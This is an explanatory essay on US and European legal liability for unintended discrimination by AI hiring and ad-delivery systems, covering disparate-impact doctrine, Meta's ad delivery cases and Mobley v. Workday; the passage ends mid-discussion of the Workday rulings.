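# Legal liability when AI agents discriminate without anyone intending it

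## What it means for an AI agent to discriminate without intent

Discrimination law bars employers, lenders, landlords and others from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. People who share one of these traits make up a protected group. Legislators wrote most of this law with human decision-makers in mind, whose motives a court could try to infer from their words and conduct. Companies now leave many of the same decisions to software, which can disadvantage a protected group even though nobody at the company wanted or asked for that. It is then unclear who is liable for the harm and what the people harmed would have to prove.

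An AI agent is software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. An ad optimizer is a narrow agent that gets a budget and a goal, such as cheap clicks, and chooses which users see an ad in each auction. A model that scores loan or rental applications is a borderline case, since it only produces a number, and a person or a fixed rule then acts on it. Agents built on large language models have far more freedom to choose their steps. One may search for job candidates, read their CVs, write to them and book interviews, deciding the order as it goes. Most of the decided cases concern scoring and optimizing systems. Applying those rulings to language-model agents is often sensible, but it is an inference that courts have barely begun to test.

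Such a system often involves two companies, the vendor that supplies it and the deployer that uses it on people. In the older, legal sense of the word, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Software is not a person in law, so it cannot be a legal agent, but its vendor can.

### From a neutral goal to an unequal result

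The legal debate goes back largely to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which examines how predictive models come to disadvantage protected groups and how US employment law would treat the result. Barocas and Selbst wrote that the discrimination is almost always an "unintentional emergent property" of the algorithm's use, not something its programmers chose. They had already taken the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), which describes each stage of building a model.

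Suppose a company's only instruction to a recruiting agent is to fill a set of posts at the lowest cost with people who will stay at least a year. The instruction does not mention race, and the company has removed race from the data.

The company had to choose that target as a stand-in, because software can't measure whether someone is a good employee. It could as easily have picked sales per hour or supervisors' ratings, and reasonable people will disagree about which is best. Each choice produces a different shortlist, and some disadvantage protected groups more than others.

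The agent then needs examples, so it takes the records of past employees, each labelled "stayed" or "left", and looks for features that separate them. Labels can be wrong, as when managers have marked down disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues. The model is then trained on the low marks as if they were accurate. Accurate labels, such as whether someone stayed a year, can also reflect discrimination. Barocas and Selbst make this point about accurate records in a footnote on hostile workplaces, where the hostility damages people's performance. If Black employees left early because of how supervisors treated them, the dates are correct, but the agent still learns to rank similar people low. Having too few records of a group causes another problem. If a firm has employed few older workers, and the good ones had unusual backgrounds, the model will mostly learn what good younger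 workers have in common.

The features that best predict the target may also be proxies, meaning neutral-looking inputs that carry information about a protected trait. Evolv, which sold software for predicting staff turnover, found that commuting distance was among the best predictors of who would quit. It dropped the factor because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies went on using it. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model excludes race but includes where applicants shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in. Those inputs predict default partly because of what they reveal about race. Deleting one proxy, or race itself, may therefore change little when dozens of other inputs together carry the same information.

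Cost can produce a disparity even where the predictions are sound. Employers can learn the reputation of a candidate's university for free, but they have to pay to find out what the candidate can do. Reputation may be good enough for judging most applicants, but it is less accurate for groups that attend well-known universities at lower rates, so employers wrongly pass over more of them. An agent told to minimize cost has no reason to pay for better information. The same problem arises in outreach. If other advertisers bid up the price of showing ads to women, an agent seeking cheap clicks will buy more of them from men.

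Finally, an agent's choices shape the data it learns from later. The recruiting agent finds out whether people stay only if it invites them and the company hires them. Suppose that three of the first four hires with long commutes happen to leave. The agent then gives applicants with long commutes lower scores and invites fewer of them, so it collects hardly any evidence that could correct its estimate of how likely they are to stay. A bad early guess can persist for years, and the records will appear to confirm it.

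### Disparate treatment

None of this fits the most familiar kind of discrimination claim, disparate treatment, because the plaintiff usually has to prove intent. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The trait need only be one motivating factor among several, and an employer cannot defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

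A decision-maker can know about a harm without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case about a state government, but courts have used the same distinction under the statutes. An employer that discovers its agent is turning away Black applicants, and leaves it running because it is cheap, would probably be acting "in spite of" the harm.

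It is also unclear whose intent would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the candidates: the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected that data and tuned the system, and the users. The list can change from one use to the next because AI systems often use components from other companies.

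Disparate treatment still covers some cases, such as when a company feeds race into the model directly or deliberately chooses proxies to hide a prejudice. Barocas and Selbst thought this second danger real but secondary, since job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an elaborate disguise. If a model reconstructs race from shopping habits and postcodes without anyone planning it, Banks and colleagues expect that courts would not treat this as racial classification, given how formally the Supreme Court has defined the term.

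### Disparate impact, from *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

Disparate impact is the claim that fits discrimination without intent. It covers unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, which some statutes make unlawful without any proof of intent. The claim comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to the labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of the labor department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any department except labor. The pass marks were near the national median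 for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case before the EEOC, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included both of Duke Power's tests. The Court accepted both pairs of figures, although neither described Duke Power's own applicants.

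The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the new requirements, and the Supreme Court did not disturb that finding. It noted in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The workers still won, because the Court held that lack of intent "does not redeem" procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the workforce, while employees hired without diplomas under the old rules were doing well and earning promotions.

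That last part of the reasoning applies poorly to AI agents. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its criteria were related to the work. A learning system selects criteria because they predict something, so its deployer will often have the evidence that Duke Power lacked.

Later rulings filled in the doctrine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) an employer defended a promotion exam on the ground that Black candidates had done better than white ones in the final count of promotions; the Supreme Court held that a balanced "bottom line" does not excuse a discriminatory step along the way. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) the Supreme Court extended the analysis from tests to subjective and discretionary selection. *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) then weakened the claim, chiefly by leaving the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff throughout. Congress answered with the Civil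 Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The test now runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same need with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

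Normally the plaintiff has to challenge each practice separately. But if the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the whole process counts as one practice under the U.S. Code. The remedies are narrower than for intentional discrimination. A court can order back pay or a change of practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages.

### Which statutes allow the claim

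The 1991 text of Title VII clearly allows disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the EEOC's current reading of that text unconstitutional, but its opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still be sued. The Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Lower courts had accepted them for decades before the Supreme Court confirmed them in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), provided the plaintiff can trace the disparity to a specific policy. Two other employment statutes matter for AI. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly forbids selection criteria that screen out disabled people without a job-related reason. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows impact claims by employees but gives employers an easier defence,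 and courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring such claims too.

Disparate-impact liability is weaker under other laws, and Banks and colleagues call even the statutory foundations "rickety". Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to anyone who receives federal funds, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only agencies, not private parties, can enforce it against disparate impact. The Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rule in December 2025. Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact is disputed. Regulators long held that it does, but the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a second opinion in June 2026 that it does not. The Voting Rights Act has had a results test since 1982, but the Supreme Court has narrowed it considerably. The Constitution provides no basis for disparate-impact claims, because the Equal Protection Clause bars only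 intentional discrimination.

### The recruiting agent under the three-step test

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black candidates are qualified and available for the posts. In the company's records, people with short commutes stayed longer, so the agent has learned to favour short commutes. It invites 500 of the white candidates and 300 of the Black candidates to interview.

The selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. This is far below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, under which a group's rate deserves scrutiny when it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the statute would remain in force without them.

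Courts also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. Overall the agent invited 800 of 2,000 people, a rate of 0.40. If that rate applied equally to both groups, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0219.

The actual difference is 0.20, so z = 0.20 / 0.0219 ≈ 9.1. Courts commonly consider chance an implausible explanation when a difference reaches two or three standard deviations.

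The two measures can disagree. If each group has only 20 candidates and the agent invites 10 from one and 6 from the other, the ratio is still 0.60, but z is about 1.3, which is not statistically significant. If it invites 500 and 450 out of 1,000 each, the ratio is 0.90, well above the usual 0.80 threshold, but z is about 2.2, which is significant. Since AI agents tend to process people in large numbers, statistical significance will often be easy to show, and the parties will dispute whether the gap is big enough to matter and what caused it.

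The plaintiff has to name the practice that caused the gap. If engineers can rerun the agent without commuting distance and most of the gap disappears, the practice is the preference for short commutes. If the agent combined hundreds of inputs whose effects nobody can separate, the plaintiff would rely on the exception for inseparable processes. *Watson* should help against a language-model agent that forms something like an overall impression of each CV, though this extrapolates from a case about human supervisors. Under *Teal*, the company cannot excuse the gap in invitations by showing that its interviewers evened out the numbers afterwards.

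Scholars expect plaintiffs to lose on the business necessity defence. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Plaintiffs can in theory challenge a model that predicts badly, but it is much harder to challenge one that predicts well because the trait the employer wants really is unevenly distributed across groups. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* cites the same worry from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who argue that a proxy by definition helps the system reach its legitimate objective, so companies will rarely have trouble with this defence.

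The argument is strong, but it assumes the objective is justified. The statute ties necessity to the position, so a target with little bearing on the job fails however accurately the agent predicts it. "Will stay a year" is easy to defend if the posts need six months of training, but not if the work is seasonal. The company must also show that commuting distance predicts staying. Courts differ on how much proof they demand, with some accepting a "manifest relationship" between trait and job and others looking for a significant correlation with job performance. Validation can also mislead, because if the old records reflect bad treatment of Black employees, the model will appear to work well when checked against them. On the facts as given, a company with a proper validation study probably gets past this step, while one without a study is in the same position as Duke Power.

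The plaintiff can still point to a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the company retrains the agent without commuting distance. The agent then invites 420 white and 380 Black candidates, a ratio of 0.90 with z about 1.8, and the share of hires who stay a year falls from 70% to 68%. A plaintiff who can show a court those figures, and show that the company saw them and refused to switch, has a good case. The alternative can also lie outside the software. Barocas and Selbst stress that employers can change the conditions that make people leave, and here a travel allowance might keep long-distance commuters in their jobs.

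The figures are hard to get because someone has to run the alternative, and only the vendor or the deployer has the system. A deployer that bought packaged software may be unable to alter it, which makes it awkward to claim that the deployer "refuses" a better version. Barocas and Selbst concluded that only a much stricter reading of business necessity would ensure that faulty models fail the test, and that such a reading would all but end the use of data mining in hiring. Chiraag Bains is more hopeful, arguing in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for a civil rights advocacy group, that the prospect of liability pushes developers to test for disparities and fix them before anyone sues. Both views can be right, because a rule can improve the conduct of careful companies and still be hard for an outsider to enforce against careless ones.

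The law also limits how the company can repair the system. Title VII forbids different cutoff scores by race, so the company cannot lower the cutoff for Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Dropping commuting distance for everyone before the agent goes into use is much safer, because *Ricci* left employers free to consider racial effects while designing a test. But Banks and colleagues warn that the Court's growing insistence on colour-blindness threatens the practice of choosing between models by their racial effects.

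### Agency law, consumer protection and product liability

Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for wrongs that its legal agent commits within the scope of the work, even if the principal is not at fault. But this still requires an underlying wrong. If a claim requires a discriminatory motive and no person or company in the chain had one, the principal isn't vicariously liable. Agency law is most useful in combination with disparate impact, where it can add defendants. In 2024, for example, a federal court allowed claims to proceed against the software vendor Workday as a legal agent of the employers that used its product.

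Under US consumer protection law, a regulator can challenge a practice as unfair without proving intent. The practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Someone turned down by a hidden model could hardly have avoided the injury. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law, but it has given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported in August 2026. States have similar statutes, and their attorneys general can still bring such cases. Job applicants fit less easily under these laws than borrowers or shoppers, because an applicant is not obviously a consumer.

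Product liability requires a defect that causes harm. A claimant alleging a design defect often has to point to a reasonable safer design. This resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, except that the claim is against the maker, whose motives don't matter. Yavar Bathaee, whose work *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* discusses, has made a related proposal to replace intent tests for AI in general with negligence or strict liability, depending on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. The obstacle for discrimination claims is that product liability developed around bodily injury and property damage, and it seldom covers the lost chance of a job or a flat.

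## Meta's ad delivery system

An advertiser on Meta's Facebook or Instagram provides an ad, a budget, an audience and a goal such as clicks. Meta's software then chooses which people in that audience see the ad. Regulators and civil rights groups in the United States and Europe have challenged those choices, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. Rulings about this software apply only by analogy to a language-model agent that runs a whole recruitment campaign.

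### How the auction decides who sees an ad

Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads whose audiences include that user. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

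The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's models set every term in the formula.

Suppose a warehouse operator aims a job ad at 1,000 men and 1,000 women and will pay $1 per click. There is one auction per person, the quality score is zero and the budget does not run out. If the model predicts that 2% of the men and 2% of the women will click, showing the ad once is worth $1 × 0.02, or 2 cents. Suppose also that shops bid more for women, so the best rival ad is worth between 0 and 4 cents for a man and between 0 and 5 cents for a woman, with every value equally likely. The job ad then wins 2/4 of the auctions for men and 2/5 of those for women, so it reaches 500 men and 400 women, an audience that is 56% male.

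If the model predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 1 cent when shown to a woman. It therefore wins 3/4 of the auctions for men and 1/5 of those for women, reaching 750 men and 200 women. The audience is 79% male, even though the employer asked to reach everyone and offered the same price per click for men and women.

A larger bid can remove the part of the gap caused by prices. If the predictions were equal at 2%, a $2.50 bid would make each showing worth 5 cents, enough to win every auction.

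### What the field experiments found

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads promoting science and engineering careers and found that Facebook showed them to more men than women, even though it had more female users and women were more likely to click. They argued that women's higher click rates made them cost more to advertise to, so the ads lost more of the auctions to reach women.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested that explanation by running the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At very low budgets more than 55% of the people reached were men, and at high budgets fewer than 45% were. A small budget was therefore enough to skew delivery toward men.

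An ad's content can strongly affect whether men or women see it. Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with the same budget and no targeting by sex. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. The pictures accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers swapped them mid-run, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had changed how often they clicked.

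To test whether Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures in ads, researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook delivered these invisible images much as it delivered the visible ones. Among all US users, the male images went to audiences about 60% male and the female images to audiences about 45% male. Viewers could not tell the images apart, so the skew must have come from Facebook's own predictions.

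The job ads covered eleven occupations, each with five different pictures, and ran for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy. Facebook does not report the race of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some media markets and Black voters from others, and inferred race from location. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi ads was 75% Black. Because all these ads ran at once and competed for the same people, differences in demand from other advertisers could not explain the contrast. The audience for housing ads also varied, from over 72% Black for some ads to only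 51% Black for others.

These results date from 2019, before Meta changed how it delivers housing ads, and the researchers did not claim that they described job or housing ads in general. The researchers also told Facebook to optimize for clicks, which are a poor measure of who would apply for a lumber job or do it well. The experiments do show that ad delivery can be skewed even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

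Later audits tried to rule out other explanations. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, describes one in which University of Southern California researchers placed the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. Only Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed by sex. Another, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), found that for-profit college ads went disproportionately to Black users and public college ads to white users. Such audits rely on the tools open to any advertiser and aggregate reports of who saw an ad, so they can show that delivery differs but not which part of the model is responsible.

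### The federal case and the variance reduction system

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened a complaint against Facebook in August 2018. On 28 March 2019 it charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act, both through the targeting options it sold and through its delivery of ads. Facebook had just settled several private lawsuits by removing age, sex and ZIP code targeting from housing, job and credit ads, but this did not change how it delivered them. It replied to the charge that HUD had "no evidence" that delivery contributed to discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their experiments in April.

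Meta chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits and that they had a disparate impact, affecting users differently according to their protected group (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). The two sides filed a settlement with the complaint. Meta denied all wrongdoing and the court made no finding of liability (U.S. Department of Justice, *Settlement Agreement*, 2022), so the case did not decide whether skewed delivery breaks the law. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a variance reduction system (VRS) for housing ads.

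VRS compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw. The actual audience is the people who were shown this ad. For each sex or racial group, VRS takes the group's share of the eligible audience's ad views and its share of this ad's views. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares. If men and women in the warehouse example normally see equal numbers of ads, each sex has an eligible share of 50%. The ad's actual split was 79% to 21%, so the variance is

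½ × (|0.50 − 0.79| + |0.50 − 0.21|) = 0.29, or 29%.

Users report their own sex. Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the ad's bids to reduce it. The module that chooses whether to raise or lower them receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts which adjustment will bring the audience closer to the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, if this works, the result is no different from using the traits directly. The design probably lowers the legal risk because it avoids an explicit racial classification, but a court that insisted on colour-blindness could still object to its purpose.

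The agreed targets specified what share of ads had to stay within a variance limit. For example, among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, the variance had to be at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%. Guidehouse (2024), an outside reviewer, verified that Meta met the targets for January to April 2024. Guidehouse worked from aggregate figures that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own.

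Imana and colleagues ran 36 identical pairs of ordinary ads, for products such as hair care, golf and college courses. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched VRS on, and left the other unlabeled. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. The variance by sex was usually small even without VRS. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS on. This makes those ads look close to the baseline by construction, but the direction of the effect is still hard to doubt.

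With VRS on, however, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. For the hair-care ad, reach fell in both compared groups in four of six comparisons. The warehouse example shows how reach can fall. Multiplying the bid for women by 3.75 would raise the share of auctions the ad wins for them from 20% to 75%, the same as for men, and the ad would reach 750 of each. Cutting the bid for men to about 27% of its original level would also equalize the shares, but the ad would then reach only 200 of each. Both approaches have zero variance, and the settlement did not prevent the second.

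Imana and colleagues found two more gaps in the terms. The settlement counted showings rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass. It also counted every ad above the threshold equally, although a few large campaigns account for most of what people see. In the sample of political ads they used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of showings. Meta could in theory have left all of those large ads uncorrected and still met the 81% target for race, though the researchers had no evidence that it did.

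Meta also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it seems to have had much less effect. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-care ad with each label on three audiences. Without VRS, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The housing label brought this down to 43–44%, but the job and credit labels only to 55–60%. This was a small test with one ad, but it suggests that an employer should not assume VRS has balanced its job ads.

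When the parties agreed the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since then, but the limits on targeting outlasted the settlement's term. A Meta help page still described them on 30 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of changes to companies' terms. However, those limits govern what advertisers may choose, and the delivery problem arises after that choice.

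### Section 230 as a defence

Platforms sued over ads in the United States usually invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A website is therefore generally not liable for an unlawful ad that a user posts, although a newspaper can be liable for printing one. For ad delivery, the question is whether the harm comes from the advertiser's content or from the platform's choice of who sees it.

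In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let Samantha Liapes, then 48, proceed with a suit alleging that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires intentional discrimination. The court found her allegations sufficient because she claimed that Facebook had advertisers select viewers by age and sex and used those traits in its own ad delivery. It rejected immunity under Section 230 because, on those allegations, Facebook had helped create the illegality by designing tools that sorted people by protected traits. This reasoning is less useful against a system that never receives anyone's age or sex and only predicts clicks from behaviour.

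*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* comes closer to that situation because it concerns ad delivery rather than targeting. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in the District of Columbia on 11 February 2025. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges the same racial steering of college ads that the 2024 audit found.

The complaint relies on two local statutes. The D.C. Human Rights Act bars businesses open to the public from denying anyone the full and equal enjoyment of their services for a discriminatory reason, and the Center argues that personalized ads are one of Meta's services. Violating that Act in dealings with consumers can also violate the Consumer Protection Procedures Act. The second count alleges that Meta deceived Black users by telling them it chose ads for their relevance and value while steering education ads partly by race. Under the consumer statute's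 misrepresentation and omission provisions, a plaintiff need not show that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was misled. A company could therefore be liable for describing its algorithm inaccurately even if it never intended the racial pattern.

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let both counts proceed (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Meta had argued that the Human Rights Act covers advertising in a separate provision, on ads that announce a refusal to serve someone. Williams held that this provision did not apply because the complaint concerned the steering of ads, not what they said. Meta also argued that the Center had alleged neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams called the claim an "archetypal allegation" under the Act, but gave detailed reasoning only for disparate impact. There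 she found a sufficient link between the delivery algorithm, which is an identifiable practice, and a disparity in who sees which ads. Whether the disparity is justified remains open.

On Section 230, the judge held that Meta is immune only from liability for harms that originate in other people's content. Meta would have had no ads to steer if colleges had not supplied them, but this made no difference. The Center does not object to any particular ad and would have the same complaint if every ad were accurate and lawful.

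This is persuasive, but the trial judge had to accept the allegations as true, and the District's highest court had not considered the point when she ruled. A higher court could still decide that choosing an audience for someone else's material is part of publishing it. The case was pending in November 2025, according to Brody, who had led the legal team that developed it.

### The Dutch and French findings

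The European cases began with job ads that the campaign group Global Witness placed on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France took the results to their national authorities.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled first, finding on 18 February 2025 that Meta Platforms Ireland had committed indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The Institute also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to keep it from reinforcing stereotypes (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender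 discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that investigates discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report back.

Neither decision is binding as a court judgment is, and neither body fined Meta, but both decisions went further than any American ruling on the same conduct. The Justice Department's case ended without a finding, and the District of Columbia judge decided only that the Center could try to prove its claim. The Dutch and French bodies decided that the pattern was discrimination and held the platform responsible, rather than the employers that placed the ads. The Dutch reasoning is the stricter of the two for a company with a learning system, because Meta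 had to account for what its algorithm did and could not rely on the fact that outsiders were unable to inspect it.

### Did the advertiser or the platform cause the skew?

A disparate-impact claim needs a practice that causes the disparity, and several parties contribute to the outcome of an auction. The employer picks the picture, the budget and the goal. Rival advertisers set the prices. Meta predicts who will respond, and it designed the auction that combines these inputs. In the warehouse example, rivals' prices alone moved the audience from 50% to 56% male, and Meta's predictions raised that to 79%. Nobody outside Meta could separate the two effects for a real ad, because Meta does not tell advertisers its bids or its estimated action rates.

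The experiments mostly suggest that the platform causes the skew. Facebook steered ads to different audiences even when their images looked like identical white squares to viewers, and LinkedIn delivered the same job ads without a significant skew. Brody also describes a construction workers' union that tried to counter the pattern by buying neutrally targeted ads with pictures of women. Facebook still showed the ads to an audience that was two-thirds male.

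Meta's rules make it harder still to blame the employer. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026), an advertiser with a job ad for the United States, Canada or Europe cannot select users by sex or set different bids for different users. These rules stop an employer from excluding women, but they also stop it from paying more to reach women when its ads go mostly to men. The employer can still change the picture, spend more or advertise elsewhere. But Facebook showed advertisers a breakdown by sex in 2019, so an employer that recruited only through Facebook and watched its ads go to men for months would struggle to deny responsibility for its choice of channel.

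Meta's main reply is that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. When groups differ in what they click on, this is a fair description of the system and gives Meta a legitimate interest to plead. It does not explain Lambrecht and Tucker's result, in which women were more likely to click but still saw fewer ads. An accurate prediction of clicks also does not show that the people left out were uninterested in the job or flat, since a 1% click rate among women still means that some of them were interested.

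According to Brody, the company also says that discrepancies even out at scale. Even if they do across all ads, a woman who never sees an engineering vacancy gains little from extra ads for nursing. The Supreme Court rejected a similar "bottom line" defence in *Teal*. Brody relies on the older *Henderson v. United States* (1950), which held that a railway could not justify refusing a passenger a seat by showing that it served people like him on average. *Henderson* involved open segregation, so it supports the principle that the law protects individuals but does not settle whether an unintended statistical skew is unlawful.

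Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to VRS that divides an ad's budget between demographic groups, and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Meta could argue that there is no better way to run the auction, but this result would help a plaintiff who has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, though the comparison was with VRS and not with the original system. Meta could also say that the law forbids splitting a budget by race because it uses race explicitly. VRS avoids that objection by keeping race out of the individual bids, but advertisers reach fewer people as a result.

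## Mobley v. Workday: the software vendor as the employer's agent

Meta both built and ran the system that chose who saw an ad. In hiring, the software vendor and the employer that uses the software are usually separate companies. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco, is the leading American case on whether applicants can hold the vendor liable. The disputed products score, match and rank applicants, so they are much less autonomous than a language-model agent that runs a whole recruitment campaign.

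### A complaint against the vendor alone

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes his allegations. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and has been rejected every time. He applied to one company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. At Hewlett Packard, he applied for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Many applications required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, which he says people with depression are likely to do worse on.

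Mobley sued on 21 February 2023 under Title VII, the age and disability statutes and an 1866 civil rights law. He sued only Workday. This made some sense for proving a disparity, because one rejection by one employer is very weak evidence of one, and Workday was the common factor in all his rejections.

The first complaint called Workday an "employment agency", a type of business the statutes regulate separately from employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that one problem was that Mobley had not alleged whether the tools applied employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. His amended complaint added the theories that Workday acted as the employers' legal agent and that it was an "indirect employer" with the power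 to interfere in applicants' dealings with the companies they applied to. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

### The July 2024 order

On 12 July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed most of the others. Mobley had argued that Workday intended to discriminate because it knew what effects its tools had. Lin held that awareness of a harmful effect is not intent, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Feeney*. She allowed him to ask to restore the claim if discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, revealed a discriminatory motive.

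She also rejected the employment-agency theory, this time for good. An employment agency must "procure" employees, which she took to mean finding them. Mobley found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. The EEOC had argued that screening and referral were enough, but Lin disagreed, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green pointed out. A language-model agent that searches for candidates and writes to them might qualify as an employment agency, because it does find people for the employer. No court has yet applied the definition to such an agent.

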